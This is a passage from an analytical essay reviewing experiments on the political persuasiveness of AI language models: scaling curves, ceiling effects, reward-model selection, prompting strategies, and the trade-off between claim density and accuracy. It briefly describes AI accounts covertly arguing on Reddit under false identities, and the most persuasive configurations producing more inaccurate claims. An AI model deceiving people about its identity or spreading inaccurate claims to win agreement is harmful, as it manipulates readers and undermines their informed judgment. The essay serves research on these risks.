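Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that when several causes occur together and a researcher measures only one, that one gets credit for the others' effects. Larger models may also pick better evidence or anticipate objections more often. If the models that do this are also the ones that stay on topic, adjusting for task completion removes much of the contribution of better arguments too. Arguments could also keep improving after the task completion score reaches 3.

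Adjustments of this kind can mislead even in a randomised experiment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates by controlling for something the treatment may have changed. The evidence here is weaker still, because model size was not randomly assigned. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, say that statisticians have for decades criticised the standard way of testing such explanations, and recommend building the test into the experiment instead. Editors could correct the grammar and topic of small models' messages, and software could randomly show each reader either the original or the corrected version. If the corrected messages were as persuasive as those of the largest models, task completion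 would be a convincing explanation.

The published article is more cautious than the preprint about why larger models have an advantage. The preprint's abstract states that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage, whereas the article calls task completion a "potential mediator" (a possible intermediate step) and advises readers to treat the inference as tentative.

The perfect scores are firmer evidence than the adjustment. Much of the improvement from 70 million parameters to a few billion probably came from models more often writing readable English on the right topic and for the right side. A model that always does this cannot become more persuasive that way. But the requirements are very low, and a dull leaflet and a brilliant speech would both score 3, so any further gain has to come from differences among competent messages. The researchers found no such difference in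 the other features they measured, though 24 models is a small sample for finding one.

### Where the result applies

The experiment tested general-purpose models from early 2024 or before. They wrote short messages, similar to a leaflet, an email or a social media post, without any information about the individual readers. The readers were all Americans recruited through one online platform, and they leaned liberal, Democratic and female. If such people are easier to persuade, the experiment overstates every model's effect, but probably by similar amounts, so the shape of the curve would change little. Readers in other countries might differ in other ways besides how easily they are persuaded, and the experiment didn't include any.

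A 200-word message also limits what a capable model can do, because the model cannot find out why the reader disagrees or answer an objection. Hackenburg and colleagues thought it plausible that larger models had persuasive abilities that such short messages could not reveal. They put the ceiling for these messages at roughly 12 points for models without special training in persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, they later tested live conversation and training aimed at persuasion.

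This leveling off is only partly reassuring for anyone worried about propaganda. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters wrote messages about as persuasive as the human ones after training on 10,000 examples that anyone can download. A campaign that wants large numbers of competent short messages would therefore gain little by waiting for a larger model.

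## Whether the plateau lies in the models or in the measures

In the 2024 experiment on static messages, the estimated curve levelled off at roughly 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The models may have reached the limit of their ability. But a curve can also flatten while models keep improving if there is a ceiling effect, where the answer scale has no room left or participants won't change their views any further. Small samples can also hide real differences between models, because the estimates are too noisy to detect them.

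### The end of the scale

Someone who already rates a policy at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points, however good the argument. Suppose one persuader raises anyone's rating by 20 points and a better one raises it by 30, unless the rating reaches 100 first. In an audience where half the people start at 30 and half at 50, nobody reaches 100, so the average effects are 20 and 30 points. In an audience where half start at 60 and half at 85, the people at 60 still move the full distance, but the people at 85 move only 15 points with either persuader, so the averages are 17.5 and 22.5. The better persuader's lead falls from 10 points to 5 only because the audience is different.

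Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. They estimated that AI's lead was smaller among people who already agreed more with the policy. At the 25th percentile of prior agreement, where people mostly disagreed or were lukewarm, AI beat the humans by 8.7 points. At the 75th percentile, it led by 3.7 points. The researchers note that people who already agreed may have had less room to change.

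The room left on the scale could by itself explain a gap of this size. If the two percentiles were at 30 and 70, and everyone moved by a fixed share of the distance left to 100, the lead would be 70/30, or 2.3, times as large in the less favourable group. The reported leads differ by a factor of 2.4. But people who already agree have probably also heard more of the arguments, which would produce the same pattern. One check is how many people finish at or near 100. If few do, the end of the scale did not limit how far they moved.

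For the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten policies on which both Democrats and Republicans had held moderate views on average in earlier research. This makes a ceiling effect less likely, though a moderate average can still include many people near 100. Participants gave no opinion beforehand, so the researchers couldn't group them by their initial views.

Some arithmetic suggests that the end of the scale mattered little anyway. Suppose starting opinions run evenly from 0 to 100, and a persuader can move everyone by *d* points where there is room. People who start above 100 − *d* hit the end, and the average effect is

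average effect = *d* − *d*²/200

A persuader able to shift opinion by 12 points loses only 0.7 of a point this way, while one able to shift it by 50 loses 12.5. Around 12 points, each extra point of persuasive ability still adds about 0.9 to the measured effect, so the end of the scale could hardly have flattened the curve there. Real opinions may cluster more at the extremes. If a fifth of the audience started at exactly 100, they could not move any higher, which would shrink every model's effect by a similar proportion and leave the shape of the curve much the same.

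### Coarse answers

A scale with few answer options can hide differences even when nobody is near the top. In the table, persuader A moves each of five invented listeners by 8 points, and persuader B moves each by 13. The last two columns show how the same people would answer on a five-point scale where 0–19 counts as 1, 20–39 as 2, and so on.

| Before (0–100) | After A | After B | Five-point answer before | Five-point answer after A or B |
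|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 33 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| 45 | 53 | 58 | 3 | 3 |
| 55 | 63 | 68 | 3 | 4 |
| 65 | 73 | 78 | 4 | 4 |

With either persuader, the average on the five-point scale rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and the share of supporters, counting 4 and 5 as support, rises from 20% to 40%. A's 8-point shift therefore appears as 0.2 points on one measure and 20 percentage points on the other, and neither measure shows B's advantage.

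With thousands of listeners, some would be at every distance from the boundaries, and B would usually come out ahead. A yes/no question can still create a false plateau when opinions bunch together. Suppose 20% of an audience are within 10 points of becoming supporters, and another 5% are between 10 and 20 points away. Moving everyone by 10 points wins over 20%, and moving everyone by 20 points wins over 25%. Doubling the shift in opinion therefore gains only a quarter more supporters.

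The choice of measure also affects how impressive a real result sounds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then treated one of their questions, about paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a ballot and counted neutral answers as votes against. On that measure, the conversation shifted 21 voters in a hundred.

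These two results are closer than they look. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) notes that a yes/no answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. A shift of 21 points is then 0.42 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 the researchers found on their full set of questions.

Coarse answers are unlikely to explain the 2024 plateau, because participants answered four questions on a 0–100 scale. Anthropic's seven-point scale from the same spring was more likely to miss small changes in opinion.

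### Percentiles of human replies

OpenAI used posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview to compare its models with people. It collected posts in which someone explained an opinion, along with persuasive replies written by people, and asked its models to reply to the same posts. Raters then saw a post with one reply and graded the reply from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these grades, calculated the chance that a random model reply would score higher than a random human one, and called this chance the model's percentile.

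In December 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles of human persuasiveness, below the 95th percentile that OpenAI treated as the threshold for superhuman performance. The following month, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reported the same range for o3-mini.

A percentile cannot go above 100. A runner who beats everyone in a race by a second has the same rank as one who beats them by a minute, and in the same way a percentile doesn't show how far a model is ahead of the best human. Progress also becomes hard to see well before 100. If human and model scores follow bell curves of equal width, the percentiles correspond to these leads over the average human reply:

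| Percentile | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 1.8 |
| 95 | 2.3 |
| 99 | 3.3 |
| 99.9 | 4.4 |

A model that nearly doubled its lead from 2.3 to 4.4 standard deviations would rise by only 5 percentile points.

With grades from 1 to 5, the practical limit can be lower still. If a tenth of the human replies received a 5, a model that received a 5 every time would outscore only 90% of them. Counting ties as half a win would raise that to 95%, but OpenAI counts only results above 95% as superhuman, so even a perfect score would fall short.

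Percentiles also depend on how the test works. Linch notes that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, but at about the 98th when researchers from Zurich covertly used it to argue on the forum itself. The live experiment measured whether people changed their minds rather than how raters graded the arguments, and the AI accounts used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. The gap between GPT-4o's two results is about twice the range OpenAI reported across its models.

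OpenAI also ran a test that avoids the human ceiling. Raters saw short political messages from two models and chose the more persuasive one, so a much better model could have won almost every time. In December 2024, a version of o1 without its safety restrictions won 47.1% of its comparisons with the latest GPT-4o. In the January results, o1 won 53.3%. These nearly even results suggest that the models had similar percentiles because they were about equally persuasive, at least in this kind of writing.

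### Limits in the audience

Listeners may be unlikely to change their minds much, even when the scale could record a larger change. People who know an issue well have already considered many of the arguments. Others have a stake in it. A landlord who would lose money from rent control, for example, will probably oppose it whatever anyone says.

In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue. The lead was smaller but still clear, at 5.4 points, among people who knew more.

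In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so the people with the strongest views had the most room to move on the scale. They moved, if anything, less than people near the middle, although this result depends on how the researchers analysed the data. The chatbot moved supporters of a basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22. A lack of room is a poor explanation for this difference, because the chatbot was pushing both groups away from their own end of the scale, and the opponents were probably harder to persuade.

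Political advertising offers the best-known evidence that people are hard to persuade. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people over 29 weeks. They randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. The campaign advertisements changed opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. They changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

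The effects were also similar across the audiences and messages tested. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people in contested and safe states, and attacks worked about as well as praise. This could mean that voters have a low limit on how far any message will move them.

But these were all short, professional advertisements, mostly about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, two people most voters already had opinions about. The experiments can't show what a different kind of persuader would achieve, or how people respond on less familiar subjects. The campaign advertisement that Chen and colleagues tested raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, so a short video can have a large effect on some questions.

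Hewitt and colleagues' data also suggest that persuasion depends on the subject. They analysed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In 2020, the average advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 percentage points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in races for lower offices, where voters usually know less about the candidates. In 2018, the figure for lower offices was 2.3 points. Familiarity with the candidates may explain the difference between the 2020 races, but not why lower-office advertisements worked so much better in 2018.

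### Differences too small to see

Noise doesn't bend a curve in any particular direction, but it can make a better model look no different from a worse one. The number of people needed to detect a difference of *d* points between two models is roughly

people per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is again the standard deviation of people's answers, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 27.1 after an attempt at persuasion. With that figure, the formula gives these sample sizes:

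| True difference between two models | People needed per model |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 460 |
| 3 points | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 2,880 |
| 1 point | 11,500 |

Reliably detecting a 1-point difference takes more than twice the 4,800 people per model needed for a 1-point margin of error, because an experiment with that margin would still miss a true 1-point difference about half the time. Comparing all 24 models from the 2024 study this reliably would take about 276,000 participants, more than ten times as many as the study had.

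Asking for opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the first answers account for 64% of the variation in the final ones, and about 4,100 people per model are enough to detect a 1-point difference.

Another source of noise is that some messages are more persuasive than others, and adding readers doesn't reduce it. In the 2024 study, the effects of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, even after allowing for the issue and the model. Each model wrote only 30 messages, so even with millions of readers, a comparison between two models would have had a margin of error of about 1.7 points from variation between messages alone.

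The comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus with Qwen1.5-7B are therefore even less reliable than the number of readers suggests. Each would have about a one-in-four chance of missing the 4.7-point gap that the fitted curve implies.

Live conversation reduces the problem with messages because the model writes new text for every participant. In the last of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions before and after the conversation and had nearly 20,000 participants for four models. This let them distinguish an effect of 11.8 points from one of 10.5, a difference too small to detect in most of the 2024 comparisons.

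Research on advertising shows the same benefit from larger samples. Coppock and colleagues could not rule out that all their advertisements worked equally well. With about fifteen times as many people, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the true effects of their advertisements varied, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.5 points depending on the election. This variation is small in absolute terms but roughly half the size of the average effect, so it's common for an advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than average.

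### Larger shifts on similar scales

Researchers can test whether listeners or the measurement scale stopped the 2024 models at about 12 points by trying a different kind of persuader on a similar scale, as the later conversation experiments did. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move British participants by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points.

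The comparison is not exact, because the 2024 participants were Americans reading about American policies. But all three studies recruited people through the same online platform and used 0–100 scales, and it would be surprising if British people could be persuaded much more than Americans. Twelve points was therefore not the end of the scale, and probably not the most that such participants would move. The 2024 plateau is better explained by the models, or by how little a single short message can persuade anyone.

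The end of the opinion scale will limit measured effects more if AI becomes much more persuasive. Suppose starting opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A persuader who could move everyone 37 points, given enough room, would have a measured effect of about 30, and one who could move them 55 points would have a measured effect of about 40. A graph of these results would begin to level off even if the persuaders were improving steadily. Researchers can reduce this distortion by reporting results separately for people who start out opposed, since they have the most room to move.

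## 2025: conversation, training and prompting move people more than size

The British participants who moved more than 12 points were taking part in the largest experiments on AI persuasion up to that time. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, released a preprint in July 2025, and published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science* that December. In the experiments, 19 models tried to persuade 42,357 people on 707 policy stances, and the researchers collected 76,977 responses. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, the format, and what the model knew about the person, and measured the effects on the same 0–100 agreement scale.

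Participants rated a stance, explained their view in their own words, chatted with a model for two to ten turns and rated the stance again. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about harmless topics such as cats and dogs. Weighting the main results to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed them.

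### Conversation against a single message

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages moved readers by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved people 2.9 points more (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). GPT-4.5's messages moved readers by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved people 3.6 points more (2.6 to 4.7). The article reports these increases as 41% and 52%, but its figures for GPT-4o give an increase of about 48%.

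The advantage of conversation may come partly from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth itself, since seven turns leave room for much more argument than 200 words. To separate the two, researchers could give another group a written text as long as a typical conversation.

A month later, the researchers asked people from the first experiment for their opinions again.

| | Straight afterwards | One month later |
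|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) |
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) |

About 36% of the conversation's effect remained. Participants in the same experiment also had a second conversation, on a wider range of issues, and 42% of its effect remained. Nine minutes with a chatbot can change some opinions for at least a month. But about half of the static message's smaller effect also remained, so the conversation's lead shrank to 0.2 points, give or take about 2 points. The 41% to 52% advantage was measured just after the conversation, and much or all of it may fade within weeks.

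### What size added

Among ten open-weight Qwen and Llama models that the researchers gave identical chat training, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.8 points (1.4 to 2.3). Across all 17 models without persuasion training, including those that companies had post-trained, the gain was 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). Among the companies' models alone it was 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.9), so size may have made no difference there, or as much as it did elsewhere.

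The table shows some of the individual results. The figures for computation in the last four rows are outside estimates.

| Model | Who post-trained it | Training computation (operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | The researchers | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | The researchers | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.4 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | The researchers | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 (5.1 to 7.4) |
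| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Alibaba | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 (7.6 to 9.8) |
| Llama3.1-405B | The researchers | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.3) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 (7.8 to 9.4) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.8 (10.9 to 12.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 (9.7 to 11.4) |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 (7.9 to 10.2) |

The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B started from the same pre-trained model, but Alibaba's was 2.4 points more persuasive. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase in training computation, gaining that much from size would take about 20 times as much computation. Grok-3 probably took about 12 times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, yet it was 2.7 points less persuasive than GPT-4o's March 2025 version.

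The largest gap between models of similar size is between the two releases of GPT-4o. In a direct comparison across all the conditions of the third experiment, the newer release was 3.5 points more persuasive (2.9 to 4.1). *How do AI models persuade?*, an account by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, notes that this exceeds the gain the fitted line predicts even from a hundredfold increase in computation. The predicted gains are 1.6 points for ten times the computation of current frontier models and 3.2 points for a hundred times.

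The comparison assumes that only post-training changed between the releases, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Estimates of GPT-4o's size are also rough, and the study's supplement lists a figure four times as high as the one in the main article. If both releases came from the same pre-trained model, an error in the size estimate would matter little to this comparison because it would apply to both.

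### Was the 2024 curve wrong?

The 2024 experiment on static messages found a gain of 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3) for every tenfold increase in parameters. Among models trained on the same amount of text, ten times the parameters means ten times the computation, so this gain can be roughly compared with the 1.8 points in conversation. The two slopes don't support Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that conversation may gain more from scale than static messages do. The intervals overlap, and if anything the slope in conversation is shallower. The 2024 study included much smaller models, down to 70 million parameters, and improvements among these may have made its curve steeper.

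It is also uncertain whether the line bends. The researchers compared a straight line (on a logarithmic scale of computation) with a flexible curve by testing how well each predicted the result for a model left out of the fit. Across all the models, the straight line did very slightly better. Among the ten with identical chat training, the curve did better, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the researchers kept the straight line. There is a hint of a bend in the results for the three Llama models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times the computation and added 2.7 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took about six times as much and added 0.8. The margins of error are too large to be confident that the line bends, but if it does, the predicted gains for future models are too high.

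The new results weaken one argument from 2024 for a ceiling on persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores for task completion, which suggested that larger ones might have nothing left to improve. Both releases of GPT-4o can surely write coherent English on the right topic and for the right side, yet one was 3.5 points more persuasive than the other. Models can therefore differ a good deal in persuasiveness even after they have mastered those basics.

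### Training a model to persuade

There is no evidence that OpenAI aimed to make the March release of GPT-4o more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods intended to increase persuasiveness.

The first was to train Llama models to imitate the AI in about 9,000 successful conversations from the first experiment. After these conversations, people had moved further than their starting opinions and backgrounds would predict. The training added only 0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.7). One plausible reason is that many of the conversations succeeded by luck, because the person was easy to persuade or answered carelessly.

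The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores another model's output. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much the person would agree with the stance at the end, based on the conversation so far. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The researchers count this as post-training, although it doesn't change the persuading model's parameters and the extra computation happens during the conversation.

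A simple calculation shows when such selection helps. Suppose the possible replies vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of *s*, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with their true persuasiveness. If both follow bell curves, the average gain from picking the best-scoring of 12 replies, compared with sending a random one, is

gain = 1.63 × *r* × *s*

With 20 replies, the multiplier rises only to 1.87, so writing more candidates soon stops helping much. The gain also depends on how much the replies vary in quality. A model can improve a lot if it writes mostly mediocre replies and an occasional excellent one, but choosing among 12 equally good replies gains nothing.

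| Model | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.9 (5.1 to 6.8) | 9.0 (8.1 to 9.9) |
| Llama3.1-405B | 7.6 (6.9 to 8.4) | 9.8 (9.0 to 10.5) |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 10.5 (9.7 to 11.4) | 11.8 (10.9 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 (10.9 to 12.6) | 12.7 (11.9 to 13.6) |

The smallest model's effect rose by 51%, the largest increase the researchers report for post-training, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The reward model added 2.3 points (1.9 to 2.8) for the two Llama models together, and an average of 0.6 points (0.2 to 1.1) for the companies' models in the second and third experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues think the companies' own post-training may have made their models' replies more alike, so the reward model had less variety to choose from.

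In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make tiny, downloadable models as persuasive as the companies' huge ones. The experiment supports a narrower claim. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model by imitation raised its effect only from 5.9 to 6.7 points. The model matched GPT-4o when a specially trained version of GPT-4o chose its replies, so the system still relied on a large model. A small reward model might work as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

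The method could also do better than it did here. The reward model selected only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not switch from a story to statistics when statistics would have worked better. A later paper, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), describes a way to train a model to persuade over several turns, with other language models as the listeners.

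### Instructions and personal details

Changing a model's instructions takes almost no effort. In each conversation, the model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic set only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The others described strategies from research on politics and psychology, including storytelling, moral reframing (linking a policy to values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing).

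The middle column below shows how much more or less persuasive each strategy was than the basic instruction, averaged over all three experiments. The last column gives the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Difference from basic instruction (points) | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.4 (0.9 to 1.8) | 12.4 |
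| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 (0.8 to 1.7) | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.5) | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 (−0.5 to 0.4) | 6.9 |
| Basic instruction | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.3) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 (−2.0 to −1.1) | 2.4 |

Asking the model for facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. That gain is larger than the fitted line predicts from ten times the training computation. Deep canvassing and moral reframing had weaker results, but they may still work when people use them. Listening may mean less to someone who knows or suspects that the listener is a machine, and a nine-minute chat leaves little time to draw out a person's views and then argue.

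Personalisation made much less difference. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the later experiments, the model or the reward model could also receive details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average (0.2 to 0.6), and no single method added as much as 1 point. But even a model without these details could respond to what the person wrote during the chat. The estimate therefore measures the effect of knowing about someone in advance, and a model that could not adapt at all might do considerably worse.

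### Everything at once

To estimate how persuasive an AI could be under the most favorable conditions, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, training, instructions and personal details would work best. They predicted the effect of each conversation without using its own result, to avoid inflating the estimate. They then measured how much participants had changed their views in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The average effect was 15.9 points. Among people who disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points (the preprint gave 26.5).

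The 15.9 points therefore come from a mixture of the most promising set-ups, but anyone could get most of that effect by picking a good model and telling it to use facts. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 told to use facts and evidence moved people by 15.5 points (14.1 to 16.9), averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personal details. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved them by 15.4 (14.0 to 16.7).

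The separate gains also don't simply add up. One likely reason is that several of the methods work the same way, by getting the model to say more things that sound informative.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation its information density, or claim density. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

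Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the combinations the researchers tested, and 75% among the companies' models. The reward model increased the number of claims by 1.2 for the Llama models, where it increased persuasion a lot, but by only 0.3 for the companies' models in the third experiment, where it increased persuasion less. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that claim density also accounts for much of AI's lead over human persuaders.

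This is good evidence that claims matter, but it doesn't prove that they cause the whole difference. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or write more. The 2024 analysis of task completion had the same problem. Some results also don't fit. In the third experiment, for example, the instruction to show that other people agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction but was slightly less persuasive.

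Grok-3 is the clearest exception. The table shows results from the third experiment when the models were told to use facts and evidence. The last column gives participants' average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they had learned a lot.

| Model | Claims | Rated accurate | Persuasive effect (points) | "Learned a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 | 72 |
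| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 | 80 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 | 75 |

At 0.30 points per claim, the newer GPT-4o's 17 extra claims should have made it 5.1 points more persuasive than the older one, and the actual difference was 5.0. By the same calculation, Grok-3 should have beaten the older GPT-4o by 7.3 points, but it beat it by only 1.4. Grok-3's low accuracy doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since multiplying its claims by the share rated accurate gives about 16 accurate claims, as many as GPT-4.5 made.

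How much participants felt they had learned matches the persuasive effects more closely than the number of claims does. Perhaps a claim helps only if the listener takes it in, and 35 claims are too many for a short conversation. But people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to say they learned a lot, so this measure could partly reflect persuasion instead of explaining it.

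Most of the conditions that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. The accuracy ratings in the table come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which checked every claim and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's, and the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, models made 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

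Comparisons of these ratings are more reliable within an experiment than between experiments. GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third, although the model name and the kind of task were the same. Within the second experiment, its claims were 13 percentage points less accurate than those of GPT-3.5, a much older model.

False claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to use made-up information, the share of its claims that were accurate was 2.5 percentage points lower than when they asked it only for facts. Its persuasive effect was also 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third experiment, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect, but inaccurate claims were associated with no gain. AISI suggests that a model pushed to produce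 more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material.

If that is right, persuading people with more facts has its own limit, because any policy has only so many true and relevant facts in its favour. Larger models may have learned more of them. Among the ten models with identical chat training, accuracy and persuasiveness both rose with size, accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (2.3 to 7.8) for each tenfold increase in computation. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness therefore comes from how developers train and instruct their models, and doesn't apply to every improvement in persuasion.

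### Why slow gains from size don't mean a plateau

Better post-training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The old and new versions then sit one above the other on a graph of persuasiveness against training computation, but a graph against release date shows a rise. GPT-4o's two releases followed this pattern. A larger model can also be less persuasive than a smaller one, as Grok-3 was, even if size still helps.

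The 2025 results partly support one of the three claims people make when they say that persuasion has saturated, the one about model size. Gains from size were modest and may be shrinking. But the claim that no method adds much is wrong, since a few lines of instructions raised persuasion more than a tenfold increase in computation probably would. If there is a limit to how far listeners can be persuaded, it is above 15 points for conversations of this kind.

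The gains from better methods might not continue either. Telling a model to use facts gives a one-time gain, and the reward model added little to the models that were already the most persuasive. The 3.5-point improvement in GPT-4o comes from a single comparison between two releases. OpenAI may not have intended that improvement and could reverse it in a later update. To show that frontier models are becoming steadily more persuasive, researchers would need to test several generations on the same issues with the same kind of participants.

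## Whether newer and more capable models persuade better

By mid-2025, studies comparing AI with human persuaders had given no clear sign that newer models did better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies, with 17,422 participants and models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with AI ahead by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09).

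The individual results varied more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues looked at three possible reasons: the model, the topic, and whether people read a static message or had a conversation. None had a significant effect alone, but together they explained about 82% of the variation between studies. However, the analysis fitted six numbers to only twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted noise.

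In the combined analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better relative to humans than GPT-4, which did better than the Claude models. This order is weak evidence that persuasiveness fell as models improved, because the analysis could hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Every GPT-3 result came from static messages and every Claude result from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, in two studies on different topics. The human persuaders and their incentives also differed between studies.

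A fairer test puts several models in front of the same audience, on the same issues and with the same control group.

### Seven models and a campaign advertisement

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, with 19,145 American participants and seven models from four developers. The first, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On immigration, the models argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. On the minimum wage, they argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Conversations lasted at most 500 seconds. Unless stated otherwise, the effects below are in percentage points on the researchers' yes/no measure.

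On immigration, every model beat the campaign video, which scored 13.5 points. The models averaged 20.3 points, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is direct because the researchers randomly assigned people to the video or a model.

The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. AI had an effect of 13.6 points, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead took a human figure from a study of the risks that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy, which they had released with three co-authors earlier in 2025. In that study, a campaign advertisement against the same policy had an effect of 9.7 points. Its participants were slightly older and had somewhat different politics, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new participants, which lowered the human figure to 5.9 points.

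AI's lead is 7.7 points using the reweighted figure, but only 3.9 points (interval roughly 0.5 to 7.3) using the original. The reweighted figure also has half the standard error of the original, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less certain. AI probably beat the advertisement on this issue too, but the size of its lead is unclear.

The earlier study found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude from the new result that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness.

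### How firm the ranking is

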